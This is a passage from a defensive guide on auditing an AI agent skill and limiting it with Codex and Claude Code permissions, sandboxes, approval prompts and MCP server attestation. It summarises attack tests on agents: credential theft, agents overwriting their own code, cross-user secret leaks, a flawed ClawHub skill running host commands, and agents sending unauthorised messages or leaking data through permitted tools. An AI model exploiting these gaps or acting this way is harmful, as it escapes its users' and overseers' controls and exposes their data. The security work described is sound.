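OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a way to set the first two limits in Codex, through named profiles that were still in beta in July 2026. A profile for "expense-report" might look like this:

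```
default_permissions = "expenses"

[permissions.expenses.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
"~/receipts" = "read"
"~/skills/expense-report" = "read"

[permissions.expenses.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.expenses.network.domains]
"accounting.example.com" = "allow"
```

The entry `:minimal` covers the system files that common programs need. The profile would also need to include the folder that holds the `receipt-tools` library, if that is stored elsewhere. With one address allowed, Codex should block all others, including the log server. By default it also blocks names that lead to a private network, so a company that runs its own accounting server would have to relax that restriction. The profile applies to every local command in the session, whichever skill prompted it.

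A limit has to cover every route to the same file or address. The University of Vermont notes that a control on Claude Code's built-in file tools doesn't automatically cover programs started from its shell, or vice versa. The auditor should therefore try to open the fake file both with the host's file tool and from a script. Anthropic also warns that a rule about a shell command matches only the command's text, so it isn't a security boundary around the program. The company recommends the sandbox for limiting file and network access.

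File rules don't hide environment variables, so the accounting key needs its own limits. If the key expires after an hour and can only submit expenses, a thief could still copy it, but the copy would stop working within the hour and would never give access to payroll.

Starting a new conversation is not enough to keep sessions separate. In all four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, one user could get the agent to reveal a secret that another user had given it. Components that must not exchange data are safer in separate containers or operating-system accounts.

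### How current hosts differ

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default without network access, in a sandbox that usually confines it to the current workspace. Under the `on-request` policy, it asks for approval when it needs to go beyond these limits, and either the user or a reviewer agent can answer. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

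Claude Code relies more on judging each action, and its sandbox is optional. It always checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The host enforces these rules, so text in a prompt or a skill can't change them. A rule can apply to a skill, an MCP server or a single tool on that server.

Codex and Claude Code resolve conflicting rules differently. Suppose an auditor denies access to a documents folder but allows access to the receipts folder inside it. Codex applies the more specific rule, so the agent can read the receipts, while Claude Code applies the deny rule and blocks it. An auditor who copies limits from one host to the other therefore has to test them again.

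Claude Code and Codex both let administrators set limits that users can't override. In Claude Code, managed settings can disable the mode that skips permission prompts. In Codex, an administrator can list the permitted profiles, and Codex then blocks all others, including any that later versions add.

Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks on each of the four open-source agents, including five that a sandbox should stop, such as collecting credentials or overwriting the agent's own code. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts:

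| Agent | Sandbox | Network filtering | Sandbox attacks that succeeded, of 5 | All attacks that succeeded, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Optional | None | 5 | 16 |
| IronClaw | For tools it runs directly, not through an MCP server | List of permitted addresses for tools | 1 | 7 |
| Nanobot | Linux only, off by default but on in the test | None | 0 | 7 |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent | Across all channels | 1 | 11 |

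The sandboxes mostly worked, but NemoClaw's did little to stop attacks that stayed inside it, such as one skill reading another's files. IronClaw's total looks better than it should because some of the attacks involve features it lacks. The tests used versions from spring 2026, and later versions may give different results.

### Approval fatigue

Confirmation works only if the user reads the request. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after too many requests. The best measurement of it so far is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

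Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts also show how little the testers would have added to it:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and missed 110.

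The 13.6% may be too low for real work, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The decline over a session could also arise partly because people who get through 50 prompts differ from those who stop earlier. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. But users show similar habits in its usage data, approving 97% of permission prompts and starting a quarter of interactive sessions in the mode that skips them.

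The evidence that a classifier stops prompt injection is weaker. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But without auto mode or other safeguards, the average success rate against those models was only 0.09%, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of the plan rejections probably concern the design of the work rather than its safety, but they show that people still read some requests. An auditor should therefore reserve confirmation for rare actions with serious consequences, and use folder and network limits for the rest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

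Submitting expenses once a month is rare enough that the user can approve each submission. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule for the script would prompt the user even in auto mode or if the user had already saved a rule allowing the command.

### Attested admission of MCP servers

A remote MCP server runs outside the host's sandbox, so an organisation has to decide whether to use the server at all, with which tools and for which data. The official MCP registry doesn't settle this, since it doesn't review servers. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes a check that the host performs before it uses a server:

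1. The host fetches a short signed document from a fixed address on the server. The document states the server's identity, its publisher and its clearance, meaning the most sensitive class of data it may handle.
2. The host looks for the signer's key in a list that the organisation approved in advance. Each key on the list can vouch only for certain clearance levels.
3. The host verifies the signature, which fails if anyone has altered the document.
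4. The host compares the clearance with the level that the task requires, and refuses if it is too low.
5. If the document names the addresses at which it is valid, the host checks that the server is at one of them.
6. For each tool call, the host repeats the clearance check and refuses any tool that is not on the organisation's own list for that server. It records every decision in a log that reveals tampering.

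Suppose the accounting service offered an MCP server. A company that classes expenses as confidential would require `rank(server) ≥ rank(confidential)`, so a server cleared only for internal data would fail at step 4. If the server passed, the company could permit its tool for submitting expenses but not the one for deleting records. An injected instruction to delete records would then fail before the host sent anything.

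In Metere's tests, a language model generated 27,025 distinct tool names that were not on the list and 14,378 forged documents, and the host refused them all. A correct implementation would refuse every attempt, because the host accepts only exact names and the model had no approved key to sign with. The tests are therefore useful mainly for finding programming mistakes, and they found one in an earlier version.

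Attestation doesn't show that a server behaves well, and it can't stop an admitted server from misusing a permitted tool or later changing what the tool does. Metere leaves both problems to other controls. There is also little to verify yet, because public servers don't publish signed attestation documents. For Google's Gmail server, Metere's company, Enclawed, relies on a file it signs itself. The list of permitted tools is already useful, though, because hosts such as Claude Code can enforce one without a signed document.

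### Review first or containment first

Registries such as ClawHub focus on reviewing skills, labelling them and warning users. CertiK, a security company that offers its own skill scanner, argues in *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* that containment should take priority because some dangerous skills will always get through review. It accepts that review helps with sorting, but wants the host to sandbox skills by default and enforce permissions for each one.

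To support this, CertiK uploaded a deliberately flawed skill to ClawHub in early 2026. One of the registry's checks rated it suspicious, but VirusTotal's result was still pending. The skill installed without a meaningful warning, and CertiK used it to run a command on the host machine. ClawHub could close that gap by holding each skill until every scan has finished, but CertiK's general argument would still hold because scanners miss so many problem skills.

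Review protects people who never configure anything, an advantage that CertiK underrates. Containment often depends on the user, and CertiK concedes that people switch off a sandbox that breaks their skills or keeps prompting them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. In a separate report on OpenClaw, CertiK found that configuration mistakes were at least as risky as bugs in the code. A host can turn containment on by default, as Codex does, but someone still has to allow network access for each skill that needs it.

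A deeper objection is that containment can't distinguish harmful from legitimate uses of allowed access. Every agent that Pirch and colleagues tested, including the sandboxed NemoClaw, sent an unauthorised message to a stranger through the messaging channel it was allowed to use. Errico and colleagues describe an agent that discloses private data without being attacked. Its tool calls are valid and it follows every policy, but the calls in combination reveal the data. With "expense-report", a false total would go from the permitted folder to the permitted address with the permitted key, so no limit on access would stop it.

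CertiK's order is right for access that a component doesn't need, because a blocked address stays blocked even if a reviewer misses a problem. It is less convincing for components whose ordinary job has serious consequences, such as sending mail or paying bills. These components could do most of their possible harm with the access they need, so the auditor has to rely more on review, realistic test tasks and confirmation.

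### The completed record for "expense-report"

Suppose the sandbox runs of the first version showed the names of the invented shops arriving at the author's log server. Nothing pointed clearly to malice, since the script sent the log openly and left the accounting key out of it. But the log wasn't needed for any permitted task, so the auditor returned the skill and asked its author to remove the log, pin the library, and move the submission into its own script. The author did the first two.

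The revised `report.py` still posts the totals every time it runs. The auditor therefore approves it only for submissions. A user who just wants totals can ask the agent to add up the receipts without the skill. The record for the revised version might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Component | "expense-report", identified by the hash of its folder, with `receipt-tools` 1.4.2, identified by its package hash |
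| Malice | No evidence found. The author removed the log on request |
| Exposure | High. The skill runs commands, reads a credential and sends financial data |
| Task need | Submitting expenses needs the receipts, the key and the posting. Showing totals needs only the receipts |
| Scanner verdicts | No known malware. A code rule flagged the line that reads the key, which submission requires |
| Sandbox evidence | Six tasks, five runs each with and without the skill. No log, no written files and no access to the fake tax return. The script posted totals even when the user only asked to see them |
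| Other components | Unsafe beside "web-reader" or any tool that fetches web pages |
| Decision | Approve with limits, for submissions only |
| Limits | Read-only access to the receipts folder, network access only to the accounting service, a one-hour key that can only submit expenses, a separate container without page-fetching tools, and confirmation before each run |
| Tests of the limits | The script could not open the tax return. The first version could not reach its log server. The expired key failed. A phrase from another session did not appear. After a refusal, nothing reached the accounting service |
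| Remaining uncertainty | Rare or delayed behaviour, wrong totals from unusual receipts, and instructions hidden in a receipt |
| Expiry | Any change to the files, library, host or model that the tests covered, or six months after approval |

The record should also name the host and model used in the tests, and the person who accepted the remaining risk.

After five clean runs of a task, an unwanted action could still occur in up to 45% of runs, with 95% confidence, by the formula for repeated runs (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). The folder and network limits remove much of that risk, because they would block an attempt to open the tax return or contact another address even if no test had shown one. They don't prevent a wrong total, and the confirmation prompt wouldn't reveal one because it shows the command and the folder but not the amount. Someone in accounting should therefore compare the first few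 submissions with the receipts.
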